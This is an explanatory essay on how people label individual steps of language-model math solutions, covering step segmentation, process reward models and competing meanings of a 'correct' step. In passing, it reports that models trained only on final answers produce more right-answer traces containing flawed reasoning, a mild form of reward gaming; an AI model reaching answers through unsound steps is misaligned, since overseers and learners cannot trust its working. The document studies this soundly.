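# What counts as a correct reasoning step in human process labels

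## Step labels and what they are for

A process label is a judgement about a single step in a worked solution. Usually, a large language model has written a solution to a mathematics problem, and a person marks each step as correct or not. Researchers collect these labels to train other models to check reasoning, and to test how well those models check it.

Language models write out their working because it helps them solve problems. A model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on everything already written, so later lines can use a sum worked out earlier. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on a small model, which solved 20.6% of their problems when it wrote a full solution first and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer.

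A *trace* is the complete written solution, including the final answer. A *step* is a unit of the trace, often a line or a sentence, that receives its own label. A *prefix* is the problem together with all the steps up to a given point. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) caution that a trace may not represent the computation inside the network, so a process label applies to what the model wrote, not to the computation that produced it.

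Most of the early labels are for problems from two datasets, GSM8K and MATH. Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and has a whole-number answer. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Its solutions put the final answer in a box so that a program can find it and compare it with the reference answer.

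Neither collection is very difficult for current models. The best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 6.9% on MATH, but in 2025 *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues) reported a model scoring above 96.5% on the 2024 AIME, a competition whose problems are often at MATH's top difficulty level. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) classes GSM8K as a saturated legacy benchmark. Newer labelling projects use Olympiad proofs and research-level physics, but the labels made on the older problems are still in use.

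### Cutting the trace into steps

Nothing in a solution fixes where one step ends and the next begins. Uesato and colleagues treated each new line as a step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They first taught their model to write one step per line by sampling solutions in that format and briefly training it on the ones that reached the right answer. *ROSCOE* (2022), a suite of metrics for scoring reasoning, splits text at full stops. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked models to number their own steps.

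Many projects split solutions into steps at double line breaks, which models tend to put between paragraphs. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found the resulting steps too uneven to label consistently. Some solutions were split into short, incomplete thoughts, while others had long paragraphs containing several inferences each. They deleted every line break and asked a second language model to insert new ones without changing the words. That model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes much the same procedure for longer traces, where splitting at every double break also multiplies the annotators' work. *TRACES* (2026) lists the methods in use and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is.

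How a solution is cut into steps determines how much text each label covers. If a paragraph makes four claims and one is false, it gets a single label when treated as one step, presumably "incorrect". Cutting it into four steps may instead give three correct steps and one incorrect one, which changes the solution's share of correct steps. A bad cut can also lead an annotator to mark an error where there is none. In one GSM8K trace from Uesato and colleagues, about starfish and clownfish, the annotator marked a blank line before the final answer as the first wrong step, although the researchers would have marked the solution correct.

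### What the annotator sees

Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers the problem, its correct final answer, and the steps of the model's solution, with a choice of three labels for each step. In the problem on one of their screens, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the solver has to find the numerator, which is 14. The model calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, turns this into 5x = 2(3x − 7), and expands it to 5x = 6x − 14. Each of these steps is on its own line and gets its own label. Labellers worked from the top down, and in most of the collection the task ended at the first bad step.

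Projects differ in what else they show labellers. Lightman and colleagues withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing labellers towards one approach, but showed the final answer because it can help labellers resolve their own misunderstandings. Uesato and colleagues showed GSM8K's reference solution next to the model's and asked labellers for the first bad step, if there was one. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics but still ended up supplying reference solutions, because annotators who were unsure of the right approach became slow and hesitant.

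Knowing the correct answer probably helps annotators find some errors more than others. If a trace ends on the wrong number, the annotator knows it contains a mistake. If it ends on the right number, the annotator has no such warning and may read it more leniently. Yeadon and colleagues tested a similar question with eight language models, which looked for errors in 237 physics solutions with and without a reference answer that the prompt certified as correct. When the trace's own answer was wrong, the certified answer raised the share of faulty traces the models caught by 0.299. When the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error, there was no sign of improvement (a change of −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to +0.030). Human annotators may behave differently, but a right answer doesn't warn them of faulty reasoning either.

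### Outcome labels and process labels

An *outcome label* records whether the final answer of a trace is right. For GSM8K and MATH, a program can assign this label by comparing two short strings, so outcome labels cost almost nothing. Human process labels require annotators who can follow the argument.

Outcome labels and step labels can disagree, as in a trace from Uesato and colleagues. Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20 over the weekend, 15 on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 18 on Thursday. By how many crates does he miss his target? He sold 65, so the answer is 55. The model begins with 120 − 20 − 15 − 12 − 18, which equals the answer, 55. On the next line it writes 120 − 55 = 65, as though 55 were the number of crates to subtract. The result happens to be the number Sam sold. The last line gives his sales as 65 and his shortfall as 120 − 65 = 55. The outcome label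 is therefore "correct", but the annotator marked the second line as wrong.

Cobbe and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that labelling by final answer lets some flawed reasoning through. How much depends heavily on the problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions by open-weight models that had all reached the right answer, and counted those with at least one faulty step:

| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with a faulty step |
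|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad-level problems) | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad-level problems) | 51.8% |

Stronger models still sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many disciplines, and found a reasoning error in 24 of the 154 traces with a correct answer, or about 16%. Comparing this figure with the 51.8% does not show how much models have improved, because the subjects and the rules for what counts as an error differ. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects a solution's validity, while Yeadon and colleagues do not count a claim as false merely because its support is incomplete.

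Training on outcomes alone may also encourage traces that reach the right answer through a bad step. Uesato and colleagues compared a model rewarded only for right answers with one trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models got about the same share of answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). But among traces with right answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a bad step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These numbers are noisy. The 19.8% is an average over raters, and it becomes 7.9% if both raters must object and 31.7% if one objection is enough.

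Correct steps matter in practice because a pupil who reads a worked solution needs the working to be right, and a program can filter out wrong answers far more easily than bad explanations of right ones. Some tasks, such as proofs, have no short answer to compare, so they have to be judged by their steps. Of the material that Pandit and colleagues labelled, 78.5% is open-ended in this way. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also gives a safety reason: rewarding each step directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse, while rewarding outcomes may reinforce a process nobody would approve of.

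### How a reward model uses the labels

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a language model that researchers have trained further, on process labels, to score each step of a trace. One training example consists of a prefix and the label that a person gave to its last step. The model assigns a probability to each possible label, and training adjusts its parameters so that the label the person actually chose becomes more probable. If x is the problem and y₁, …, y_t are the steps so far, the score of step t is

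p_t = P(step t is correct | x, y₁, …, y_t).

Lightman and colleagues' model predicts a single token after each step, so it can score every step of a finished solution in one pass. Their training data, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

The most common use of the scores is to choose among many attempts at one problem. Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest product of step scores, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T. They interpreted this product as the probability that every step is correct. A single doubtful step can therefore keep a solution from being chosen. Five steps at 0.98 give a product of 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.40, the product falls to 0.37.

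One can also take the minimum, which judges a solution by its weakest step. This can reverse a ranking. A solution with twenty steps scored 0.98 each has a product of 0.67, and one with five steps scored 0.95 each has a product of 0.77, so the short solution ranks higher under the product and the long one ranks higher under the minimum. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product has a slight bias against long solutions, but the choice hardly mattered in their tests. Selecting solutions by the product gave a right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum.

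Uesato and colleagues used the scores to weight votes. They sampled 96 solutions, added up the scores of those that shared a final answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and returned the best-scoring solution that reached it. Suppose forty solutions reach the answer 12 with an average score of 0.3, and fifteen reach 14 with an average of 0.9. Then 14 wins by 13.5 to 12, although an unweighted majority vote would have chosen 12.

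Whether training on process labels beats training on outcome labels seems to depend on how many labels there are. Uesato and colleagues, with a small set, found little difference in final-answer error rates, which were 14.1% with process labels and 14.8% with outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for process labels on MATH. The advantage carried over to recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, where their PRM picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time and the outcome-trained model 63.8%. They attribute the apparent conflict to scale.

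A PRM can be used to train a model as well as to rank its outputs. In one experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the model proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the candidate that the PRM scored highest was added to the solution, and the researchers then trained the model on the resulting solutions. Such training will tend to reinforce habits that annotators approve of and weaken those they mark down. The PRM learns only from the annotators' labels, not their reasons, so what it rewards depends on the labelling instructions. If the instructions tell annotators to mark true but useless remarks as incorrect, a well-trained PRM will give such remarks low scores, but it will give them high scores if the instructions let them pass.

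Not all process reward models (PRMs) learn from human labels. Some developers generate the labels automatically, for instance by estimating how likely a step is to lead to the right final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the term both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of eventual success. Automatic labels are cheap, but according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) they can still be worse than human ones. Several of the benchmarks used to compare PRMs also rely on human labels as the correct answers, so an unclear rule for labeling steps affects the benchmarks as well as the training.

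### The guidelines and the question

The main written rules for human annotators come from Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI for PRM800K (2023), Zheng and colleagues for ProcessBench (2024), Pandit and colleagues for Hard2Verify (2025), and Yeadon and colleagues (2026).

Under each labeling scheme, a person passes or fails a piece of text, and the resulting data files look much alike. But passing a step might mean that its claims are true, that it follows from what came before, that it helps, or that a solver could still reach the right answer from it. A step can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so we can't tell from a "correct" label alone which one the annotator meant.

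## Four things "correct" can mean

Truth, validity, progress and completability are each conditions on a single step, given its prefix. Most of the examples use this problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and sells 5 pens. How many pens does it have left? The usual solution takes two steps, 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31.

A step has *truth* if every claim it makes holds in the situation the problem describes. The prefix matters only because it defines the symbols. For example, "x = 14" is neither true nor false until an earlier line defines x. The step's truth doesn't depend on whether the earlier lines are right.

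A step is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps by an inference small enough to accept. The annotator assumes the earlier steps are true, even if they aren't, and judges only the inference to the new step.

A step makes *progress* if it brings the solution closer to its goal. More exactly, let d be the smallest number of acceptable steps from the prefix to the right answer, taking the prefix's contents as given. The step makes progress if it lowers d. In the pen problem, d starts at 2 and falls to 1 once the solver has written 3 × 12 = 36. For harder problems nobody knows d, so annotators can only judge roughly whether a step helps.

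A step has *completability* if some continuation reaches the right answer by valid steps that rely on nothing false, without withdrawing the original step or replacing its content. The original step may itself be false, since otherwise completability would include truth. DeepMind's 2022 rule about "major mistakes" uses a version of this condition.

### Steps that meet some conditions and fail others

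| Written so far | Next step | True | Valid | Progress | Completable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 3 + 12 = 15, so the shop starts with 36 pens | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 × 12 = 38, so the shop starts with 38 pens | 38 − 5 = 33, so 33 pens are left | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 × 12 = 36, so the shop starts with 36 pens | 36 pens make 18 pairs | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 × 12 = 36, so the shop starts with 36 pens | 36 is the largest square number below 50 | no | no | no | yes |

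The step from 15 to 36 contains two true claims and gives the solver the number needed for the subtraction, but 36 doesn't follow from 15. An annotator who labels for truth alone still has to pass the step. One could object that the word "so" expresses a further claim, and that this claim is false. Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, calls it the inference claim and words it as "If the premisses are true then the conclusion is true". But read as a plain logical conditional, that is true whenever the conclusion is true.

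In the step 38 − 5 = 33, the solver applies the right operation to a wrong number carried over from an earlier step. Labelling projects disagree about whether to count such a step as correct. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, prompts a model judge to fail any paragraph that relies on an earlier wrong one.

The remark about 18 pairs is true and follows immediately, but it doesn't bring the solver closer to 31. Model-written traces seem to contain many such steps. *Valid Necessary* (2026) reports a method that removes 31–53% of the tokens in reasoning chains on GSM8K and two question-answering datasets while maintaining accuracy.

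The false remark about squares doesn't harm the answer, because the next line can still be 36 − 5 = 31. If an annotator records only whether steps help, the data may not show the error at all. *ATTNPO* (2026) uses the labels "redundant", "necessary" and "uncertain" in its annotation prompt. "Redundant" covers both needless double-checking and steps that contain incorrect statements and make no effective progress.

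The four conditions are not fully independent. A valid step from true premises is true. A step that makes progress is completable, because d can only fall if some route to the answer remains. A true step is normally completable, since a solver can ignore it if it doesn't help, but this fails in puzzles where a step uses something up. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of methods for judging traces, mentions the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 5, 6 and 7, a player can reach 24 with 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. A player who opens with 4 × 7 = 28 has written a true equation and made a legal move, but no combination of 28, 5 and 6 gives 24, so the player has to take the move back.

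### Why validity needs a limit on step size

The words "small enough to accept" in the definition of validity may look like a detail. Without them, though, almost nothing is left of the condition. The argument has two premises:

1. In classical logic, a conclusion follows from some premises if it holds whenever they all hold.
2. A well-posed problem already fixes its answer.

The answer therefore follows from the problem alone, so a trace containing only the line "31 pens are left" is valid. So is a correct answer to an Olympiad problem with no working.

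The logician Dag Prawitz (2024) makes the same point about proofs in *The Validity of Inference and Argument*. Showing that one statement is a logical consequence of others often takes many inferences. He observes that if the conclusion of each inference only had to be a logical consequence of its premises, no proof would need more than one step. He proposes calling this weaker property soundness and keeping "valid" for inferences that actually give someone grounds for the conclusion. Aristotle similarly distinguished syllogisms in general from perfect syllogisms, which need nothing beyond their premises to make the conclusion evident.

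An inference can preserve truth without justifying its conclusion, as in an example from Paul Boghossian that Demont quotes. Someone learns that x, y and z are positive whole numbers and that n is a whole number greater than 2, and concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. The inference never leads from truth to falsehood, because the conclusion is Fermat's Last Theorem. But it would be absurd to call the conclusion justified by that one step.

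In classical logic, under the modern definition that goes back to Bolzano and Tarski, a conclusion follows only if it is true under every reinterpretation of the non-logical words, such as "pen", "sell" and "×", that makes the premises true. Strictly, then, 31 doesn't follow from the pen problem as it stands, and Prawitz notes that even mathematical induction fails the test. But annotators let solvers use arithmetic and everyday facts without stating them, and once these are added to the premises, the jump to 31 is valid. A more cautious logic would also allow the jump, because it can be made by chaining together the inferences in the ordinary two-step solution, which any reasonable logic allows.

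The premise about well-posed problems has exceptions. A word problem with a missing quantity, or with two natural readings, doesn't fix an answer. Proof tasks have no short answer to fix, but they raise a similar difficulty because a provable statement follows from the axioms. A one-line proof could then read "the axioms hold, so the statement does too". *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, by the philosopher of mathematics Yacin Hamami, illustrates the problem with the prime number theorem. The theorem has a computer-checked formal proof, so if following from the axioms were enough, a person could write down the axioms and then the theorem without leaving a gap, which no mathematician would accept.

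### An objection from formal rule systems

A formal system can define validity exactly without limiting the size of a step. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built such a system to test language models. They generated small reasoning problems from artificial hierarchies of concepts, each with a known proof that repeatedly applies a single rule. For example, the rule derives "Fae is a carnivore" from "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat". A step is *strictly valid* if it follows from earlier steps by one or more applications of the rule, and *atomic* if exactly one application is enough. Suppose the problem also says that carnivores are mammals. A model that goes straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" has written a strictly valid step that is not atomic, because it skipped "Fae is a carnivore".

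Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, likewise call a step prefix-valid if its conclusion can be derived from the prefix under a set of rules. Their definition does not limit the length of the derivation or refer to a reader.

The objection is right that a step's size can be separate from its correctness. But an annotator who can only choose "correct" or "incorrect" must still decide whether a long jump passes. Under Chi and Wang's definition, the conclusion of any correct derivation would pass even as the first line. This does no harm in their project, where they plant an error in a correct chain and need to confirm that the prefix doesn't support it. The same test would be useless for a trace that leaves out its reasoning.

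Whether a step is correct in a formal system also depends on the choice of rules. From "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals", most people would conclude "cats are mammals". Saparov and He's single rule cannot produce that conclusion, because it only applies general statements to individuals such as Fae. They had to add a second rule for chaining general statements, and they call steps that need it *broadly valid*. Atomicity gives an exact limit on step size once there is a list of rules, but nobody has written such a list for ordinary-English solutions to MATH problems.

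Hamami considers three ways of using formal derivations to limit how far a single inference can jump. If an inference is valid only when someone has written out its formal derivation, nearly every published proof is full of gaps. If a derivation only has to exist, even the one-line proof of the prime number theorem has no gaps. The third option is to require that one could produce the derivation *routinely*. This is closest to what mathematicians tend to have in mind, but Hamami finds no precise meaning for the word, since turning an ordinary proof into a formal one has almost never been routine. Software could make it routine, but then the permitted jumps would get longer as the software improved.

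### Who or what accepts the inference

Solvers can't write out everything their reasoning relies on, so readers always have to accept something unstated. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise gives the classic argument for this. In simplified form, the tortoise accepts A, and accepts that if A then B, but won't accept B until Achilles adds a premise saying that B is true if those two are. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise asks for another premise to cover the new one, and so on without end. At some point a reader has to infer the next line from the lines already on the page, without an added premise. A rule or the reader's competence therefore has to justify the inference, because another sentence in the trace cannot always do so.

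Mathematicians don't aim for completeness either. In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers and reports that authors often leave gaps on purpose, though refereeing limits some kinds. Don Fallis, whose classification of gaps Hamami uses, calls a gap "enthymematic" when the author has the missing steps in mind but doesn't write them down. An annotator can't apply that idea to a language model's trace, because the text looks the same whether the model omitted the reasoning or never did it. The annotator can only ask whether a suitable reader could accept the step as written. How much a solver may omit is therefore a policy choice, and the guidelines differ on it.

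People who label steps disagree about what a solver can leave unsaid. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of "A part of something is present in that something", a statement from a collection of science explanations. One later annotation project marked it as a necessary step and another marked it as unnecessary, so the two can't have been following the same standard. Prawitz would object to bringing in a reader. He thinks an inference can't be valid for one person and not for another, and that "evident" in Aristotle's definition has to refer to an objective property. That may be right for logic, but objective validity wouldn't tell either project which steps a solver can leave out.

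A guideline can reduce the problem by naming the reader, say a good high-school student for MATH problems, so that annotators don't rely on what each of them finds obvious. A step is then valid if it follows by an inference that this reader would accept as a single move, or that a stated set of rules allows as one. Borderline cases will remain, but annotators will be judging them by the same standard.

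### Contradictory premises

Even with a limit on step size, valid steps can lead to a false conclusion after an error. Suppose a trace contains the line 3 × 12 = 38. The problem and ordinary arithmetic give 36, so an annotator who accepts these along with the trace's line has 36 = 38. Subtracting 36 from both sides gives 0 = 2, and halving gives 0 = 1. Multiplying by 969 gives 0 = 969, and adding 31 gives 31 = 1,000. The annotator would then have to accept "the shop has 1,000 pens left" as a valid inference from the correct answer of 31.

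Logicians call this the principle of explosion, meaning that any statement follows from contradictory premises. In general, if P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any statement Q. If P is also false, Q must be true.

Without a limit on step size, then, validity would be useless as a test. Up to the first error, a claim about anything the problem settles would follow exactly when it was true, so checking validity would add nothing to checking truth. After an error that contradicts the problem, every claim would follow, and "1,000 pens are left" would pass as a valid next line. The limit rules out jumping straight to that line, but it doesn't rule out the derivation above, in which each move is small enough for a schoolchild.

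In practice annotators presumably avoid this by checking a step against the lines it uses. The step 38 − 5 = 33 uses the 38 and the number of pens sold, not the 36. Lee and Hockenmaier similarly describe automatic evaluators that first identify the premises a step depends on, which makes it possible to tell a bad inference from a good inference with bad premises. Chi and Wang get a similar result by replacing a true conclusion in a symbolic derivation with a false one and recomputing all the later steps from it. Those steps are consistent with the error but wrong about the original problem. A trace that goes on to write 36 = 38 would still pass a line-by-line check of its inferences, but an annotator would almost certainly notice the contradiction.

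### How the four compare with Lee and Hockenmaier's survey

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria that researchers use into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. They proposed this scheme because the field had no agreed one, and it is the closest thing to a standard vocabulary. Its terms only partly match the four conditions in this section.

*Factuality* concerns whether the facts in a step agree with a reliable source, which can be the problem text or general knowledge. Writing that the shop has 4 boxes would be a factuality error. Of the four conditions in this section, truth is the closest to factuality, but it covers more. A miscalculation such as 3 × 12 = 38 is false, but the survey counts accurate calculation under validity. It is less clear where the survey would put "33 pens are left" when it follows properly from an earlier mistake, because the calculation is right but the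 claim doesn't agree with the problem.

In the survey, *validity* means freedom from logical errors, but the work it covers differs in how strictly it applies this. Some researchers require that the earlier steps entail the new one, while others require only that the new one not contradict them. The step "3 + 12 = 15, so the shop starts with 36 pens" fails the strict standard but arguably passes the lenient one.

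*Coherence* means that earlier steps supply what a step needs. The survey's example of an incoherent step is "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a trace that never explains where the 42 came from. An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), treated coherence as a matter of order, so 32 + 42 = 74 is incoherent if it comes before the trace introduces 32 and 42. Lee and Hockenmaier add that a step can be incoherent and still valid if one could eventually deduce its missing premise from the problem. Coherence, rather than validity, therefore limits step size in their definitions, and they describe it as more subjective than the other criteria. Validity as defined here roughly covers both their validity and their coherence.

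*Utility* is whether a step contributes to the right final answer, and the survey gives it two readings. The narrow reading requires a step to follow a reference solution, which is stricter than requiring progress. The step 12 − 5 = 7, the pens left in the opened box, makes progress because the solver can finish with 7 + 12 + 12 = 31, but it isn't part of the usual route. Saparov and He use a similar definition, calling a step *misleading* if it starts from premises in the known proof but reaches a conclusion outside it. If the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" is misleading even when it is valid.

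Few real problems come with a known proof of that kind, so Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, replaced utility with relevance. A step is relevant if a later step uses its conclusion. Relevance is easier to check, but it requires the rest of the trace, so a step can no longer be judged from its prefix alone. Some useless steps also count as relevant. For example, if a solver writes that 36 pens make 18 pairs, and then that 18 pairs are 36 pens, the first step is relevant because the second uses it.

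On the wider reading, utility is a *value function*, an estimate of how well the solution will turn out from this point. Researchers typically obtain it by having a model continue the trace several times and taking the average or the best result. If 3 of 8 continuations reach 31, the average is 0.375. Completability is similar, but it is a plain yes or no and doesn't depend on how good the model is. The two also differ because a continuation may succeed by correcting the mistake, which completability excludes, or by making a second mistake that cancels the first.

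When developers first trained reward models on such estimates, they hoped that useful steps would mostly be valid too. Lee and Hockenmaier conclude instead that the two criteria complement each other. They cite a PRM whose developers counted a step as positive only if it was both valid and useful. It did substantially better than models trained on either criterion alone.

Some evidence suggests that people can tell these criteria apart when asked to. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang et al., 2025), six mathematics education experts took solutions that already had correctness labels and labeled each step for relevance (does it address a necessary part of the problem?) and coherence (does it follow from the steps before it?). Among GSM8K solutions with at least one incorrect step, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent still reached the right answer, compared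 with 24% of the others. The comparison included only about 50 solutions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the annotators did mark some incorrect steps as coherent.

A language model asked to make similar distinctions gave less distinct scores. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the survey's scheme, replacing validity with "faithfulness", and had GPT-4o-mini rate whole traces from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another, while factuality's correlations with those three were only 0.35 to 0.61. The three may correlate so strongly because traces that are bad in one way tend to be bad in others. The model may also have rated much the same thing three times, since it was shown the correct answer and its instructions for utility mentioned correct calculations.

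## Whether the correct solution can still be reached

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind introduced completability into human labelling with a guideline they wrote in 2022. Their annotators saw a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. The instructions define a major mistake as a step where either "the information expressed is incorrect" (the truth clause) or it would "no longer be possible to reach the correct solution without undoing that ..." (the undoing clause).

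The paper prints only that sentence of the instructions. One appendix describes how the researchers chose and checked the annotators, and another shows five traces with the steps that annotators marked. Neither explains how to treat borderline steps, so anyone who uses the labels has to judge those steps from the wording of that sentence.

### Steps that fail only one clause

One of the five marked traces contains a step that fails only the truth clause. Julia's boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet she rows, and the solver has to find how much it has taken on by the time she reaches the shore. The model works out correctly that the shore is 80 feet away and repeats that the boat takes on 2 litres per 10 feet. It then writes that for every 10 feet the boat takes on 2/10 = 0.2 litres. This is false, because 0.2 litres is the amount for a single foot, and the annotator marked it.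 But a solver could leave the line alone, go back to the 2 litres per 10 feet, and write 8 × 2 = 16, which is the right answer. (The model also ended on 16, by way of further errors.)

Another marked line does even less harm. Carl buys 60 cookies at $0.10 each, and the model correctly writes that he spent 60 × $0.10 = 6. The only visible fault is a rounding error in the line's calculator entry, which gives the price as 0.10000000000000002. Uesato and colleagues name one of the five traces as one they would have passed, but it is a different trace, so they seem to have accepted a very literal use of the truth clause.

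In the Game of 24, the opening move 4 × 7 = 28 fails only the undoing clause, because it is true but uses up two of the numbers. Such steps are rarer in word problems, where a solver can usually ignore a true line that doesn't help, but a plan can be one. After 3 × 12 = 36 in the pen problem, a solver might write "Next, add the 5 pens to the 36". The plan is hard to call false because it makes no claim about the shop, but the solver has to drop it to reach 31.

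Whether a solver can ignore a line also depends on the format. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses synthetic problems whose solutions define and compute one quantity per sentence. The most common reasoning mistake in these solutions is starting a sentence about a quantity before computing the others it depends on. The opening words, such as "Define Central High's Film Studio", state nothing false, but the model can't erase them, and the format requires it to finish the sentence with a value it doesn't have. In ordinary prose, it could stop and return to the quantity later.

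Some steps pass both clauses even where the solution visibly goes wrong. In another of DeepMind's sample traces, a bird flies 300 miles south, 36 north and 110 south, and the problem asks how far apart its two homes are. The answer is 300 − 36 + 110 = 374. The model writes that the bird travels 300 + 36 + 110 = 446 miles between the homes, and gives 446 as its final answer. The line with the sum is true, because the bird does fly 446 miles, and a solver could still follow it with the right calculation. Read literally, the rule therefore makes the final answer the first major mistake. An annotator might well mark the sum anyway, because it suggests a misreading of the question, but the annotator would then be judging progress.

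Neither clause requires steps to follow from one another or to help solve the problem. The step "3 + 12 = 15, so the shop starts with 36 pens" passes because its claims are true and 36 − 5 = 31 can come next. The useless remark that 36 pens make 18 pairs passes too. A DeepMind label of "correct" therefore means, at most, that the steps are true and the correct solution can still be reached.

The undoing clause also requires annotators to think about continuations that nobody has written. Yeadon and colleagues avoid this by recording the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the final answer, because they consider judgements about a step's later effects less reliable.

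### The right answer or a right derivation

"Correct solution" can mean the right answer or an error-free derivation. Suppose a solver writes 3 × 12 = 36, adds that 36 is the largest square number below 50 (that is actually 49), and finishes with 36 − 5 = 31, the right answer. The solver can reach 31 despite the false remark, but would have to retract it to produce an error-free derivation. An annotator who judges only whether the correct solution is still reachable would therefore label the remark "correct" under the first meaning and "incorrect" under the second.

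Under DeepMind's full rule, the choice of reading shouldn't matter here, because the aside fails the truth clause anyway. The word "major" makes this less certain, because an annotator could take it to mean that small slips don't count. The annotator could then ask whether the slip spoils the solution, which again depends on what a correct solution is.

The wording somewhat supports the answer reading. If a correct solution had to be free of false lines, every false step would fail the undoing clause, and the truth clause would add nothing. Uesato and colleagues presumably had a reason to write both. But the answer reading can't be taken quite literally, because a solver can get from any mistake to the right answer by making a second one. For instance, after writing 3 × 12 = 38, the solver can write 38 − 7 = 31.

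Under the answer reading, the undoing clause also applies to almost no steps in DeepMind's evaluation. To measure how often models reason badly, the researchers had annotators check solutions to 200 problems from each of ten models, all with the right final answer. Since these solutions reached the answer, no step can have put it out of reach unless the model later undid that step. Barring such a reversal, any error the annotators found had to be a false statement.

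Completability, as defined earlier, is a middle position because it allows a false aside to remain in the solution as long as the continuation doesn't rely on it. This seems the most natural reading of the DeepMind sentence, although the paper doesn't specify.

The term "undoing" is also imprecise. If a model writes 3 × 12 = 38 and corrects it to 36 two lines later, the line with 38 is still a major mistake under DeepMind's rule. *InT* (2026) prompts a language model to find the first "critical" error, excluding errors that later steps correct or dispute.

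### One click, a label for every step

The annotator marks one step, but the PRM needs a label for each. Uesato and colleagues label every step before the first major mistake "correct" and label that step and everything after it "incorrect". If a trace has T steps and the annotator marks step m, the label of step t is

c_t = 1 if t < m, and c_t = 0 if t ≥ m,

with m = T + 1 when the annotator finds no major mistake.

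In one example trace, Lorraine trades stickers for buttons. The model's first six lines are true, including an opening line that needlessly adds up all her stickers. The seventh line adds 3 leftover stickers to her buttons and gets 83 instead of 89, and the eighth gives 83 as the final answer. An annotator who marks the seventh line as the first error labels the first six lines "correct" and the last two "incorrect".

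The labels can look odd when the mistake comes early. In one of the five marked traces, the model has to count the children in a classroom with 30 boys. The annotator marked its garbled opening sentence about there being "1 boy for every 10 boys". After much repetition, the model writes that there are 3 × 30 = 90 girls and 90 + 30 + 3 = 123 children in the room. Both lines are true and 123 is the right answer, but the conversion labels all fifteen lines "incorrect".

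That makes sense if each label describes all the steps so far, as Uesato and colleagues define it. The label on the last line means that the trace contains a major mistake somewhere, not that 123 is wrong. The data file contains no warning against reading it as a judgment of the last line alone. The format also limits what an annotator can express, because one click can produce only seven of the 64 possible patterns of "correct" and "incorrect" labels for a six-step trace.

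The PRM's score at step t therefore estimates the probability that steps 1 to t are all free of major mistakes, so the score at the last step covers the whole trace. Suppose the first of six steps has a 0.9 chance of being right and the other five are certain to be right. A well-trained model would give 0.9 at every step. Multiplying the six scores, as Lightman and colleagues do with a PRM trained on their own labels, would give 0.53, because it would count the doubt about the first step six times.

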